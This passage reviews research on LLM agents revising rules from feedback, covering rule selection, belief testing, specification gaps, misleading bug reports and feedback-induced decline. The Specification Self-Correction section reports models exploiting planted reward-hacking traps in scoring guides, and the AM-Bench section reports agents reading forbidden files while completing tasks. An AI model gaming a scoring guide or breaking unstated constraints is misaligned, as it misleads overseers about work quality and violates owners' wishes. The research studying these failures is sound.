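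One rule required the agent to check that names matched its contacts before requesting a payment. Its average effect was −0.03, but its effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and −0.67 on tasks that involved only one app. Deleting the rule would lose the benefit, so ASSAY hides a rule only on tasks that resemble those where it did harm. Hiding rules this way raised GPT-5.1's completion rate on the standard test by 7.5 percentage points.

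The individual measurements are rough, however. Each compares about five runs with the rule and seven without it, so chance alone can give it a standard deviation of up to 0.29. With that much noise, a rule's measured effects on the 15 tasks would typically span about 1.0 even if the rule did nothing. For more than 90% of GPT-5.1's 103 rules, the effects spanned over 0.40, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that nearly every rule helps on some tasks and hurts on others, but a span of that size could be due to chance. The measurements do contain some real information, because in a control experiment, hiding the rules with the best measured effects instead of the worst lowered performance by 4.7 points.

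Removing a rule that never fires during the tests doesn't change the test results, whether the rule is useless or essential in some rare situation. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a system that learns rules for leading group discussions and keeps four counts for each rule: helpful uses, harmful uses, all uses, and consecutive rounds without use. The last two counts help distinguish an ineffective rule from an untested one.

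Some rules work only in combination, as with the two repairs to the forager's policy. Zhang (2026), in *CausalEvo*, gives a compact example with four rules and room for two:

| Rules kept | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3, or 1 and 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 0.0 |

Rule 1 averages 0.73 over its possible partners, rules 3 and 4 average 0.50 each, and rule 2 averages 0.33. Keeping the two rules with the best averages gives rule 1 and either rule 3 or rule 4, a pair that scores 0.6. But the best pair includes rule 2, which has the worst average. More rollouts wouldn't help, because these averages are already exact.

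CausalEvo ranks six candidate rules for medical calculations by swapping one rule for another, keeping three others fixed, and measuring the difference in performance. It keeps the top four. A model using the final rules solved 60.0% of 120 new cases, compared with 51.7% without rules, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 17.5 points. Zhang also shuffled the estimated values among the rules before each selection, which is a good way to check whether the ranking matters. In a separate test, the model solved 15 of 24 cases with shuffled values and 17 when each rule kept its own value, but this difference is too small to show whether the ranking matters.

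### Selecting rules for legal search

In *When Rules Learn* (2026), Tao, Hu and colleagues let agents choose which combinations of rules to test. They applied the agents to a Chinese benchmark for finding similar court cases, with 800 queries and 55,192 documents. The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The rules tell a small language model how to extend each query, for example by adding synonyms for the main legal terms.

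The agent starts with one rule written by a person and takes up to 500 steps. At each step, it writes a new rule, tests a combination of rules on 100 queries, or considers removing a rule. When it considers removal, it asks its language model seven times whether any rule should go. If most answers are yes, it asks seven times which one, and removes a rule only if more than half of the answers name it. Tao and colleagues then tested the best-scoring combination on the other 700 queries, so the results below don't include the inflated score used to select it.

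They compared this search with two simpler methods. One used the human-written rule and a set of rules the model wrote in a single pass. The other tested each rule by itself and combined the best three. The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant cases found, averaged over result lists of five lengths from 50 to 1,000.

| Model behind the agent | Rules from a single pass | Best three from separate tests | Agent's search |
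| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.88 | 59.95 | 60.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 59.95 | 60.57 | 60.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.10 | 61.20 | 61.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.32 | 60.94 | 61.55 |

BM25 scored 58.69 without any rules and 60.52 with three written by people, so all the differences are small. Testing rules separately brought most of the improvement over the single pass for the two middle models, and searching for combinations added little. The agent's search scored highest at every list length only with gpt-oss-120b. Its clearest lead was on lists of 1,000 results, where it found 82.29% of relevant cases, compared with 81.25% for the best three rules, with standard errors below 0.2.

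Tao and colleagues then tested each rule individually and grouped the rules by when the agent wrote them, using five periods of 100 steps. For both the strongest and the weakest agent, neither the median rule nor the best one improved steadily across the periods. The agents could see every earlier result, and their prompt included the discarded rules with an instruction to avoid similar ones, but they kept writing both good and bad rules. Their success therefore depended on what they did with the rules after writing them.

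The gpt-oss-120b agent increasingly planned new experiments around the best combinations it had found. In one run, the Qwen3-4B agent kept building on combinations that scored below the original human-written rule, although the model was able to write better rules.

The prompt also asked the agents to keep about six rules. The gpt-oss-120b agent kept 5.8 on average and the Qwen3-4B agent kept 37.8. An agent could test all 63 possible combinations of six rules in 500 steps, but 38 rules have about 275 billion combinations. In keeping so few rules, however, the gpt-oss-120b agent discarded some that scored almost as well as the best ones it kept, sometimes without testing them enough.

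In one published example, a model read too much into a small difference. Rules 2 and 3 together found 79.45% of relevant cases in lists of 1,000, and adding rule 1 raised this to 79.68%. The model called this "a clear synergistic gain" and decided to add rule 6 next. A rise of 0.23 percentage points on 100 queries could easily be chance. Even if the gain was real, it might have come from rule 1 alone rather than from synergy between the rules.

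### Testing what a rule predicts

All these methods judge a rule by its effect on a final score. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, judge it by whether its predictions come true. Their system stores beliefs about the environment as hypotheses of the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

This means that if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will follow. The system updates its hypotheses in four stages:

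1. The language model predicts the outcome of an action before the agent takes it. If the prediction is wrong, or if a missing fact would change the next decision, the system forms one or more hypotheses.
2. Later events test each hypothesis. The system can also run an experiment, after fixing which results would count for and against the hypothesis. If C did not hold or the result was unclear, the test counts as neither.
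3. A hypothesis becomes a usable rule once it has support from at least two episodes involving different objects. The event that first suggested it is not enough.
4. A counterexample narrows the rule to the conditions that its remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule can no longer influence decisions, though later support can restore it. The system retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

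A rule can work in some places and fail in others, which a single success rate doesn't show. Narrowing the rule can keep the part that works. The second stage also protects a rule that never fires, because without C there is no evidence for or against it.

Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. They compared it with a "frozen world model", which used the same language model to choose actions and predict outcomes but had no learned rules.

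| Language model | Frozen world model | EvoBelief | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 66.4% | 23.9 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 76.1% | 31.3 | 70% |

The gains of "23.9%" and "31.3%" in the paper's abstract are percentage points. When both systems could also look up events from earlier episodes, the gains fell to 11.2 and 21.6 points, probably because the stored events supplied some of the same information as the rules.

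One learned rule was that a fridge cools an object only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge. The system formed this rule from a task with bread and confirmed it with lettuce. In a later task with a mug, the frozen version tried to use the fridge from across the kitchen, got the reply "Nothing happens", and failed to finish the task in its 50 decisions. EvoBelief walked to the fridge first and finished in 10.

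### When a correct rule becomes wrong

Wang and colleagues also tested whether EvoBelief could drop a rule that had stopped being true. They used MiniGrid, where the agent had to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. A blue key opened the door for the first 20 episodes and a green key for the next 20, and the agent wasn't told of the change. A red key matched the door's colour but never worked. Two of the three versions had a further hidden requirement. The table gives success rates (%) with Claude Haiku 4.5.

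| Further requirement | Frozen: episodes 1–20 | Frozen: 21–40 | EvoBelief: 1–20 | EvoBelief: 21–40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.3 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| Shut the door and empty the agent's hands before lifting the box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.7 | 95.0 |
| Unlock the door, then open it with empty hands | 1.7 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 |

EvoBelief recovered well, but the second half looks better by comparison because the first 20 episodes include the time it needed to learn the original rules. On layouts that Wang and colleagues had not used while building the system, it succeeded in 69.6% of episodes in the two harder versions, compared with 1.3% for the frozen model.

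In episode 5, an experiment supported the rule that using the door while holding the blue key opens it. The rule ignored whether the door was already open, so it failed and the system retired it within three decisions. A more specific rule replaced it in episode 6 and worked until the keys changed. After that rule failed at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22, the system set aside the evidence from before the change. By episode 24, the agent was succeeding again through experiments and the language model's own choices, and in episode 26 an experiment confirmed a new rule for the green key.

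Without experiments, success in the two harder versions fell from 79.2% to 0.4%. Requiring independent confirmation before using a rule made almost no difference, with 69.6% success with the requirement and 68.3% without it. MiniGrid's actions have predictable results, so a single observation is usually reliable. In a noisy environment, one failure might be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that EvoBelief would then need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

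### Removal by selection and removal by understanding

A loop can remove a bad rule without finding out what was wrong with it, by keeping whichever version scores higher. The legal search agents mostly worked this way. A loop can also identify the error and correct it, as Kumar's agent did when it inferred that the cola can was red and stopped looking for a silver one.

Lifting only the forager's ban on red berries doesn't raise the return, so selection wouldn't favour the change. The belief behind the ban is much easier to test, because delivering one red berry to the hut shows that red berries are worth a point, whatever else is wrong with the policy. The correction would also apply to every other rule that mentions red berries, whereas a higher score would count in favour of only the policy that earned it.

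EvoBelief is closer to removal by understanding, but in ALFWorld and MiniGrid, ordinary code, not the language model, derives the hypotheses from recorded events and decides which ones to keep. The model that chooses the actions never sees the rules. The results therefore support testing beliefs separately, but they provide little evidence on whether a language model can find the false belief in a policy it wrote.

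A system can also misread the evidence about a rule. In a simulated plant laboratory, an early version of EvoBelief retired a correct rule about which nutrients make a seed grow, because nothing had grown. Growth also requires a seed in the soil, and the system couldn't observe whether there was one. Wang and colleagues changed the system to count a lack of growth as a counterexample only after the agent had planted a seed and waited long enough. In the final tests, this change prevented 35 premature counterexamples.

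Many rules contain no claim that a single observation could refute. For example, the cart policy's threshold for a fast swing is a setting, so it can't be true or false. Unless the environment is simple enough to check every case, the only way to choose between such settings is to run enough rollouts with each to tell their returns apart.

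## When the instructions themselves have gaps

EvoBelief can retire a rule that makes a false prediction, but some wrong rules make no false predictions. They are based on incomplete, contradictory or misleading instructions, so an agent can follow these rules perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

Suppose an airline tells its customer-service agent to offer $50 per passenger if a customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the booking. If a customer complains about a delay but wants to keep the booking, an agent that takes the rule literally offers nothing. That is a mistake if the airline meant to compensate every eligible customer whose flight was late.

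*PolicyBank* takes this case from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. In τ-bench, "policy" has its everyday meaning of an organisation's written rules. The language model that reads those rules and acts is the policy in the earlier sense.

### Two ways to fail

The researchers treat a set of rules as a function that permits or denies each action in each situation. The written rules are π_spec, and the rules the organisation actually wants are π_req. A gap exists wherever the two disagree:

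Gap = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

Here σ is a situation and a is an action. In the airline example, σ is the situation where an eligible customer complains about a delay but keeps the booking, and a is sending the $50 certificate. The written rules deny this action, but the required rules permit it.

In an execution failure, the agent breaks the written rules, perhaps because it overlooked one or planned badly. In an alignment failure, the agent follows the written rules but breaks the required ones, because it misunderstands what the organisation wants. Careful rereading could expose the forager's arithmetic mistake about energy, but it can't expose an alignment failure, because the agent's behaviour matches the text.

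Agents seem to understand detailed instructions fairly well, but that doesn't help if the instructions themselves are wrong. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined claims that coding agents made while repairing software, on a benchmark whose task statements spell out the required behaviour. Only 5.5% of their claims about the task were wrong, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work.

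To find gaps, the *PolicyBank* researchers looked at τ-bench tasks that four strong models consistently failed, and picked out those where the answer key contradicted the written rules. They found four:

| Written rule | What the answer key expects | Type of gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensate for a delay if the customer complains and wants to change or cancel | Compensate eligible customers who keep the booking too | False dependency |
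| Never change a booking's origin or destination | Allow a switch between airports that serve the same city | Missing exception |
| Insurance refunds cancellations for health or weather reasons | Accept other reasons as well | Ambiguous scope |
| Exchange an item only for a different option of the same product | Allow an identical replacement for a defective item | Missing exception |

### How PolicyBank revises its memory

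PolicyBank keeps a separate memory of how to interpret the written rules, without changing the rules themselves. Each entry covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured booking. It describes when it applies, what to check first, who is eligible and what to do, and it can include an insight from earlier tasks. The system writes the first entries from the rules, the tool descriptions and the structure of the database.

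During a conversation, the agent can look up the memory entries it needs, which is useful when a customer who asked about baggage then wants to cancel. After each task, a second model, the Policy Agent, reads the conversation and a developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged.

In one published example, a policy entry needed two revisions. The agent first refused to cancel an insured booking because the customer's reason had nothing to do with health or weather. After feedback, the Policy Agent broadened the entry, and the agent handled similar requests correctly. But the broader entry also permitted a cancellation that the answer key did not, so the Policy Agent narrowed it to unforeseen reasons and excluded voluntary ones.

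The researchers describe the final entry as the true requirement, but their own clarification of the rule is broader and allows any reason the customer gives. One of their test tasks even requires the agent to accept "change of plans". The test's designers apparently had more than one version of the requirement in mind.

### Results and the feedback behind them

For each of ten original tasks with a gap, the researchers wrote three related ones: a simpler version, one with a different customer or booking, and one with added complications. The agent attempted these 30 tasks immediately after the originals. The table gives the percentage it completed correctly.

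| Memory | Gemini 3 Pro, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, airline | Gemini 3 Pro, retail | Claude Opus 4.5, retail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 30 | 31 | 47 |
| Synapse | 2 | 33 | 36 | 27 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 1 | 31 | 39 | 30 |
| ReasoningBank | 23 | 45 | 64 | 45 |
| PolicyBank | 74 | 72 | 83 | 78 |

Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory learn only from successful runs, so they discard the failures that could reveal a gap. ReasoningBank also learns from failures, but it stores general lessons about tasks instead of conditions for using particular tools. The paper's abstract describes existing memory systems as having "near-zero success", but this is true only of Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory when they are used with Gemini on the airline tasks.

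PolicyBank's lead is large, but the test is narrow. All nine retail tasks concern the same gap, and the Policy Agent's prompt contains hints that almost exactly match the answers to the insurance and compensation gaps. One hint is that insurance may offer broader protection than the listed reasons. Another is that "if user wants to X" often describes when to check eligibility rather than a condition for it. The results therefore show that the system can apply such hints to particular rules, but not how well it would find an unfamiliar kind of gap.

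The feedback also supplied much of the answer. The researchers varied it for Gemini in the airline tasks:

| Feedback | Correct in one attempt | Correct in all four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory or feedback | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| The researchers' clarification of the rule | 90% | 87% |

The paper's claim that PolicyBank closes 82% of the gap to a human comes from the first column, where (74 − 1) / (90 − 1) ≈ 0.82. In the stricter second column, it closes 55% of the gap.

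Like a low return, a failed task doesn't show which rule is at fault. A person's explanation, such as "compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent", is almost the missing rule itself. The Policy Agent still has to find the clause that the explanation contradicts and write an entry that works for other customers, but the person has already done the hardest part by working out what rule is missing.

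### When the answer key may be wrong

A contradiction between the rules and the answer key doesn't show which one is wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench and took the opposite view from PolicyBank, assuming that the written rules were right and correcting the key.

Their decisions reverse three of PolicyBank's four gaps. They removed compensation for customers who kept their bookings, replaced a direct change of airport with a cancellation and a new booking, and rejected the exchange of an item for an identical one. That item has the same product number as the broken office chair that PolicyBank's agent must learn to replace.

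Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* describes a third approach, which is to remove faulty tasks. Its cleaned version of the airline tasks keeps 26 of the 50 and drops those with faults, including answer keys that contradict the rules.

*PolicyBank* notes that others regard these contradictions as annotation errors, and deliberately uses them to imitate outdated rules. This is a reasonable test of learning from corrections, but at a real airline, the same process would let a mistaken answer key teach the model to routinely pay out money against the rules. *PolicyBank*'s results depend on its assumption that the developer giving feedback is trustworthy.

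### A plausible but false explanation

Instructions can also contain too much information. People who report software bugs often add a theory about the cause, and the theory may be wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should have averaged scores over the labels the user chose, but averaged over every label instead. The person who reported the bug blamed the presence of label 0, so the agent added a special case for label 0 and left the real fault in place.

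To test this systematically, Zhang and colleagues started with bugs that at least three of five models had already solved. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a professional-sounding but false diagnosis for each, which the researchers added to the bug report. They let a coding agent investigate until it had gathered the relevant evidence, then froze the run and asked different models for the next step. o4-mini then judged whether each model had accepted the false diagnosis.

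| Model | Followed the false diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 49.3% |

Nearly all the other models scored within this range. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 5.3%, but it couldn't process some of the longer cases. In one run, the agent repeated the false claim that the code didn't handle a certain type of data correctly and wrote a redundant fix, even though it had already seen the code that did.

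These rates are approximate. Across the whole benchmark, o4-mini agreed with human judges about 76% of the time, and its instructions counted an empty response as following the diagnosis. The test also stops after one step, so an agent might have found its mistake when it ran the code if it had continued. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The basic problem remains, however. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that the most common decisive error was to act on an unchecked false assumption. The later reasoning was often consistent but relied on that assumption. Performance feedback can correct this kind of error if it causes a test to fail. In the label example, any test using labels that didn't include 0 would have shown that the special case didn't fix the bug.

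### Rewriting a flawed scoring guide

Sometimes the fault is in the guide that defines a good answer. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, had models repair such a guide without any outside score. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a task under the flawed guide.
2. It criticises its answer, still using that guide.
3. It rewrites the guide, with the task, its answer and its criticism in view.
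4. It answers the task again under the new guide.

In the writing experiment, a model might have to write a film review in an ornate style. Gallego added fake scoring code to the style guide. Under this code, any review containing an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant", would get full marks. He counted an answer as hacked if it included the word. The table gives the percentage of hacked answers for each model over 48 tasks.

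| Model | First answer | With a warning against hacking | After rewriting the guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 67 | 62 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 71 | 46 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 19 | 8 |
| Mistral Small | 57 | 50 | 0 |

The average fell from 59% to 3.2%, while the warning alone reduced it only to about 42%. Another model judged the answers against the original, untainted guide and found that their quality stayed the same or improved.

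The second experiment used coding agents that edited a Pokémon game written in assembly language. Gallego planted a claim in the agents' instruction file that a benchmark rewarded some irrelevant habit, such as ending every text with a question. There were only eight runs for each of two agents. The agents adopted the habit in 11 of the 16 runs (69%) at first and in none after rewriting the file.

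Gallego presents the method as a defence against in-context reward hacking, although these models exploited the flaw in their first answer. He argues that a model recognises the flaw after exploiting it and trying to justify the result. In one coding example, Claude did write in its criticism that it had fallen into a trap.

Some of the writing results have a simpler explanation. Step 3 prompts the model for a version of the guide to use with other language models, and the planted code is labelled "INTERNAL, do NOT release this". A model could leave the code out because of the label, without recognising it as a flaw. Gallego didn't test rewriting the guide without the first answer and the criticism, so it is unclear how much those steps contribute.

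Planted flaws are probably easier to spot than real ones. A trap word in a guide to film criticism has nothing to do with good criticism, so it clashes with the rest of the guide. If the guide had left out an important criterion instead, there might be no clash to notice.

### What a score can reveal

Performance feedback can fill a gap only if the score depends on what the instructions left out. For example, the description of the forager's game omits how long berries take to regrow. Suppose the forager has the corrected energy rule but still avoids red berries and waits at bare bushes. It brings home six berries if they all grow back within two turns, but only three if a bush needs 50 turns to recover. The model can therefore tell from the score of a single run which is true, and revise the waiting rule.

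Suppose the description also leaves out a request from the owner of the bushes to leave one berry on each for the birds. The score counts only the berries in the hut, so a forager that strips both bushes scores 6 whether or not the owner made the request, and one that leaves a berry on each scores 4. The model can't learn about the request from this feedback, and policies that violate the request score higher.

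Bayes' rule makes the point general. Let a and b be two ways to complete the description, and let f be the feedback after running policy π:

P(a | f) / P(b | f) = [P(a) / P(b)] × [P(f | π, a) / P(f | π, b)]

The first fraction on the right represents the model's opinion before the run, and the second is how much more likely the feedback is under a than under b. For the owner's request, the second fraction is 1 for every policy, so if the model starts out thinking that such a request is nine times less likely than its absence, it should still think so after a thousand runs.

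The maze walls missing from the instructions in PromptPO's task were like the regrowth time, because walls affect the return. PolicyBank's pass-or-fail signal also depended on the missing rule, since the answer key included it, so the signal could help a little.

Many practical gaps are more like the owner's request. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made each one's goal, context or constraints vague or missing. They tested five models with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and context, in 20,160 runs. They separately checked whether each run respected the original constraints, even those the agent never saw.

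When the constraints were vague or missing, the rate at which agents completed the work fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. One task, for example, is to set permissions on a directory without opening certain protected files. An agent can read a forbidden file and still set every permission correctly, so a score for the finished work would not reveal the violation.

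Someone has to supply such a constraint, either in the instructions or in reply to a question, but an agent that can finish its work without it has little reason to ask. Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions. They estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. By this estimate, answers would have recovered some unfinished work but left most constraint violations in place. Unclear goals had the opposite effect from unclear constraints, cutting completion by 57.2 points, partly because agents stopped to ask what to do.

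Questions help much more when the missing detail prevents success. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that require several software tools, then let agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table gives the percentage of tasks an agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | One detail missing | With questions | Two details missing | With questions |
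| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

The scores of 100 reflect the choice of tasks, since Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these three models could solve. Asking questions helped every model, but none got back to its original score. GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many, which takes up the user's time, and the Gemini models asked too few.

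Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be harder for agents to handle than a missing detail, because they often guess confidently instead of noticing that they need to ask. In AM-Bench, however, missing information lowered success more than vague information did. Agents there received no answers, so noticing a gap could not help them fill it.

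## When feedback makes decisions worse

A model with complete instructions and an accurate score can still make worse decisions after feedback than before. It may draw the wrong conclusion from what it reads, or stay too close to what it has already tried.

### Feedback at every step

Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, had two small language models steer an agent to a goal in MiniGrid. The models didn't write a program. At each step, the model read a text map of the grid and chose to turn left, turn right, move forward or declare the task done. The researchers started with a plain description of the game and added to the prompt one piece at a time:

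1. An instruction to reason step by step.
2. Dynamics feedback, which gives the last action and the map before and after it.
3. Reward feedback, which gives the reward for the last action.
4. Cumulative reward feedback, which gives the number of steps so far and the total reward.
5. Policy feedback, which is the model's own summary of its strategy. The model writes the summary alongside each action, and the next prompt repeats it.

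Each prompt was tested for 100 episodes on two empty grids and on a grid divided by a wall with a gap in it. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal within 100 steps.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 (8B): 5×5 | 16×16 | 9×9 with wall | Qwen2.5 (1.5B): 5×5 | 16×16 | 9×9 with wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description only | 98 | 98 | 31 | 80 | 100 | 29 |
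| + reasoning | 98 | 94 | 36 | 92 | 97 | 35 |
| + dynamics | 96 | 64 | 22 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| + reward | 93 | 63 | 18 | 63 | 89 | 0 |
| + cumulative reward | 95 | 79 | 30 | 61 | 99 | 10 |
| + policy summary | 33 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 69 | 20 |
| Description and policy summary only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 87 | 15 |
| Random moves | 44 | 11 | 6 | 44 | 11 | 6 |

In every column, one of the two prompts without feedback gave the best result. Dynamics feedback lowered the success rate in all six columns, but cumulative reward feedback then raised it in five.

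The policy summary hurt Llama most, and Llama did worse with it than an agent moving at random. When the summary also carried over from one episode to the next, Llama's success rate on the smallest grid fell from 33% to 9%. For Qwen, adding the summary to the other feedback raised the success rate from 61% to 88% on the smallest grid but lowered it from 99% to 69% on the largest.

Yang and colleagues suggest that extra feedback draws the model's attention away from the parts of the prompt that matter. This is plausible, particularly for the reward. MiniGrid gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal, so on every earlier step the prompt showed a reward of 0, whether the agent was getting closer or walking into a wall. That number was correct but didn't help the model choose the next move.

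The policy summary could also preserve a mistake. If the model summarizes its strategy as "keep moving forward", the next prompt presents this as the current policy even when the agent is facing a wall. But the paper doesn't show what the summaries contained, and this condition also required the model to output an extra field. Llama's success rate was zero, while random moves succeed 44% of the time. This suggests that Llama was repeating one action or producing unusable output, but the results don't show which.

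### Staying close to earlier results

A model searching over several rounds may receive useful results and still hardly change what it does. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested this by giving models false results. In each of five rounds, the agent chose 128 genes from more than 18,000, looking for those that change a cell in a particular way when switched off. After each round, the prompt listed the genes tested so far and their results. In a control version, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes, so the list no longer showed which genes had worked.

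The shuffling made little difference. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 78.8 of the 920 relevant genes with the true results and 79.4 with the shuffled ones. Choosing the same number of genes at random would find about 33, so Claude was using some knowledge of genetics but apparently not the feedback. The results for smaller models are less informative. Llama 3.1 scored below chance even with true results, finding 23.2 relevant genes on a dataset where random choice would also find about 33, so shuffling could not have made it much worse.

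This doesn't hold for language models in general. In a similar test on gene screens in *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), every language model performed worse without the outcomes of earlier rounds.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the shuffling result. In the study, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched seven datasets for the best protein variant, reaction conditions or material. Each candidate is a combination of components. For one reaction, these are a base, a ligand, a solvent, a temperature and a concentration. The researchers measured the distance between each new candidate and the nearest one already tested as the fraction of components that differed. If only the ligand differs, the distance is 1/5 = 0.2.

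The models stayed closer to their earlier candidates than every statistical method in the comparison except one, which changes a single component of the best candidate so far. Akke and colleagues call the models' tendency "context-stickiness". They argue that shuffling the labels may have had little effect because the same genes were still in the prompt, and the models kept choosing others like them.

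They didn't run a shuffling test themselves, and their explanation is incomplete. A model that searched near the highest-scoring genes would have searched elsewhere once other genes had the high scores. To fit the shuffling result, the model would have to search near the listed genes regardless of their scores.

In this study, the models' beliefs changed more than the evidence justified, especially after the first batch of results. Another model estimated these beliefs from the written reasoning. Although 92% of the reasoning traces mentioned exploring, a stronger stated intention to explore came with little or no increase in how far the model moved from familiar candidates.

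To test whether the history was responsible, Akke and colleagues removed the table of tested candidates from the prompt. The models in this test could still learn from the data through the recommendations of a statistical tool fitted to all the results. Without the table, the models chose less familiar candidates and explored uncertain areas about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method that deliberately includes some randomness.

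However, removing the history didn't clearly improve the scores, which were scaled so that random choice gets 0 and the best statistical method gets 1. In a comparison with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.06 to +0.02 when the prompt described the chemistry and from −0.02 to +0.05 when it didn't. The paper's statement that this "removes the failure mode" is true of the lack of exploration but not of the scores. Staying close to earlier candidates can be a good strategy when the best ones resemble each other.

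For one reaction, the best ligand was an obscure compound called CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose it in 48.5% of its experiments when the prompt disguised the chemistry, but in only 5.6% when the prompt gave the real names. With the names visible, the model strongly preferred X-Phos, which is much better known. It sometimes described CgMe-PPh as worth exploring but didn't test it, so it got little feedback that could have corrected its preference.

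### Small changes to a poor strategy

Duru and Temizel (2024), in *Adaptive Augmentation Policy Optimization with LLM Feedback*, recorded an early example of a language model failing to return to a better previous choice. They had language models choose how to alter the images used to train medical scan classifiers, for example by rotating or blurring them. Sometimes a poor choice lowered the classifier's accuracy, and in the following rounds the language model made only minor adjustments to that choice.

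Duru and Temizel concluded that the model was trying to beat only the latest result. They added an instruction to find the best policy overall. They report that the model then explored more and recovered from earlier mistakes, but they give no figures. A simpler cause may also be that the better policy was missing from the model's context, since their published algorithm builds each feedback prompt from the latest policy and its accuracy.

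More recent agents keep a full record of their work and still rarely change strategy. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analyzed 1,338 runs in which coding agents had ten hours to improve a language model by training it further. They counted a change of strategy whenever an agent switched its training method, data source or sequence of training stages. Only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next, or 2.1%, included such a change. Otherwise, the agents adjusted details such as the learning rate.

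Each agent also favoured one method, whatever the task. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all the model's weights (71.9% of runs), while Codex usually began with a method that trains only a small number of them (89.5%). On a set of competition mathematics problems, where final scores were close to zero, even the agent that switched methods most often did so in only 10.6% of transitions.

A low rate of switching isn't necessarily a mistake, because the first strategy may be the best one. Lim and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which they gave Claude Code a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed problems. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 33.3% to 48.6%, but Claude Code followed all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. In one case, the second agent suggested reinforcement learning,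 and Claude Code wrote the program but never ran it.

On each benchmark, the researchers then copied a run partway through and told the copy to switch to a particular strategy. The copy finished ahead of the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it always decided to continue as before.

The successful switches show that the agent could carry out a better strategy but didn't choose it. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the researchers chose both the alternative strategy and when to switch, and made only one comparison per benchmark. On the benchmark with the 17.4-point gain, scores from complete runs of the same agent had a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

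### Rewards and reflections that helped

In other experiments, models improved considerably with feedback. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) gave models all their previous attempts at a task, each with a numerical reward but no written comments. The prompt asked for either an answer unlike the earlier ones or the best answer the model could produce from them.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, and a separate call to GPT-4.1 scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24. After 50 attempts per problem, the method solved 90% of the 100 problems at least once. Fifty independent attempts per problem solved 49%, even though a program picked out any correct answer among them.

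The scores in the Game of 24 were the model's own estimates, but the method also worked with rewards from the environment. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game about science experiments, agents earn points for completing parts of a task. Song and colleagues report that the method had an advantage of about 20% over the other methods in this game after enough attempts.

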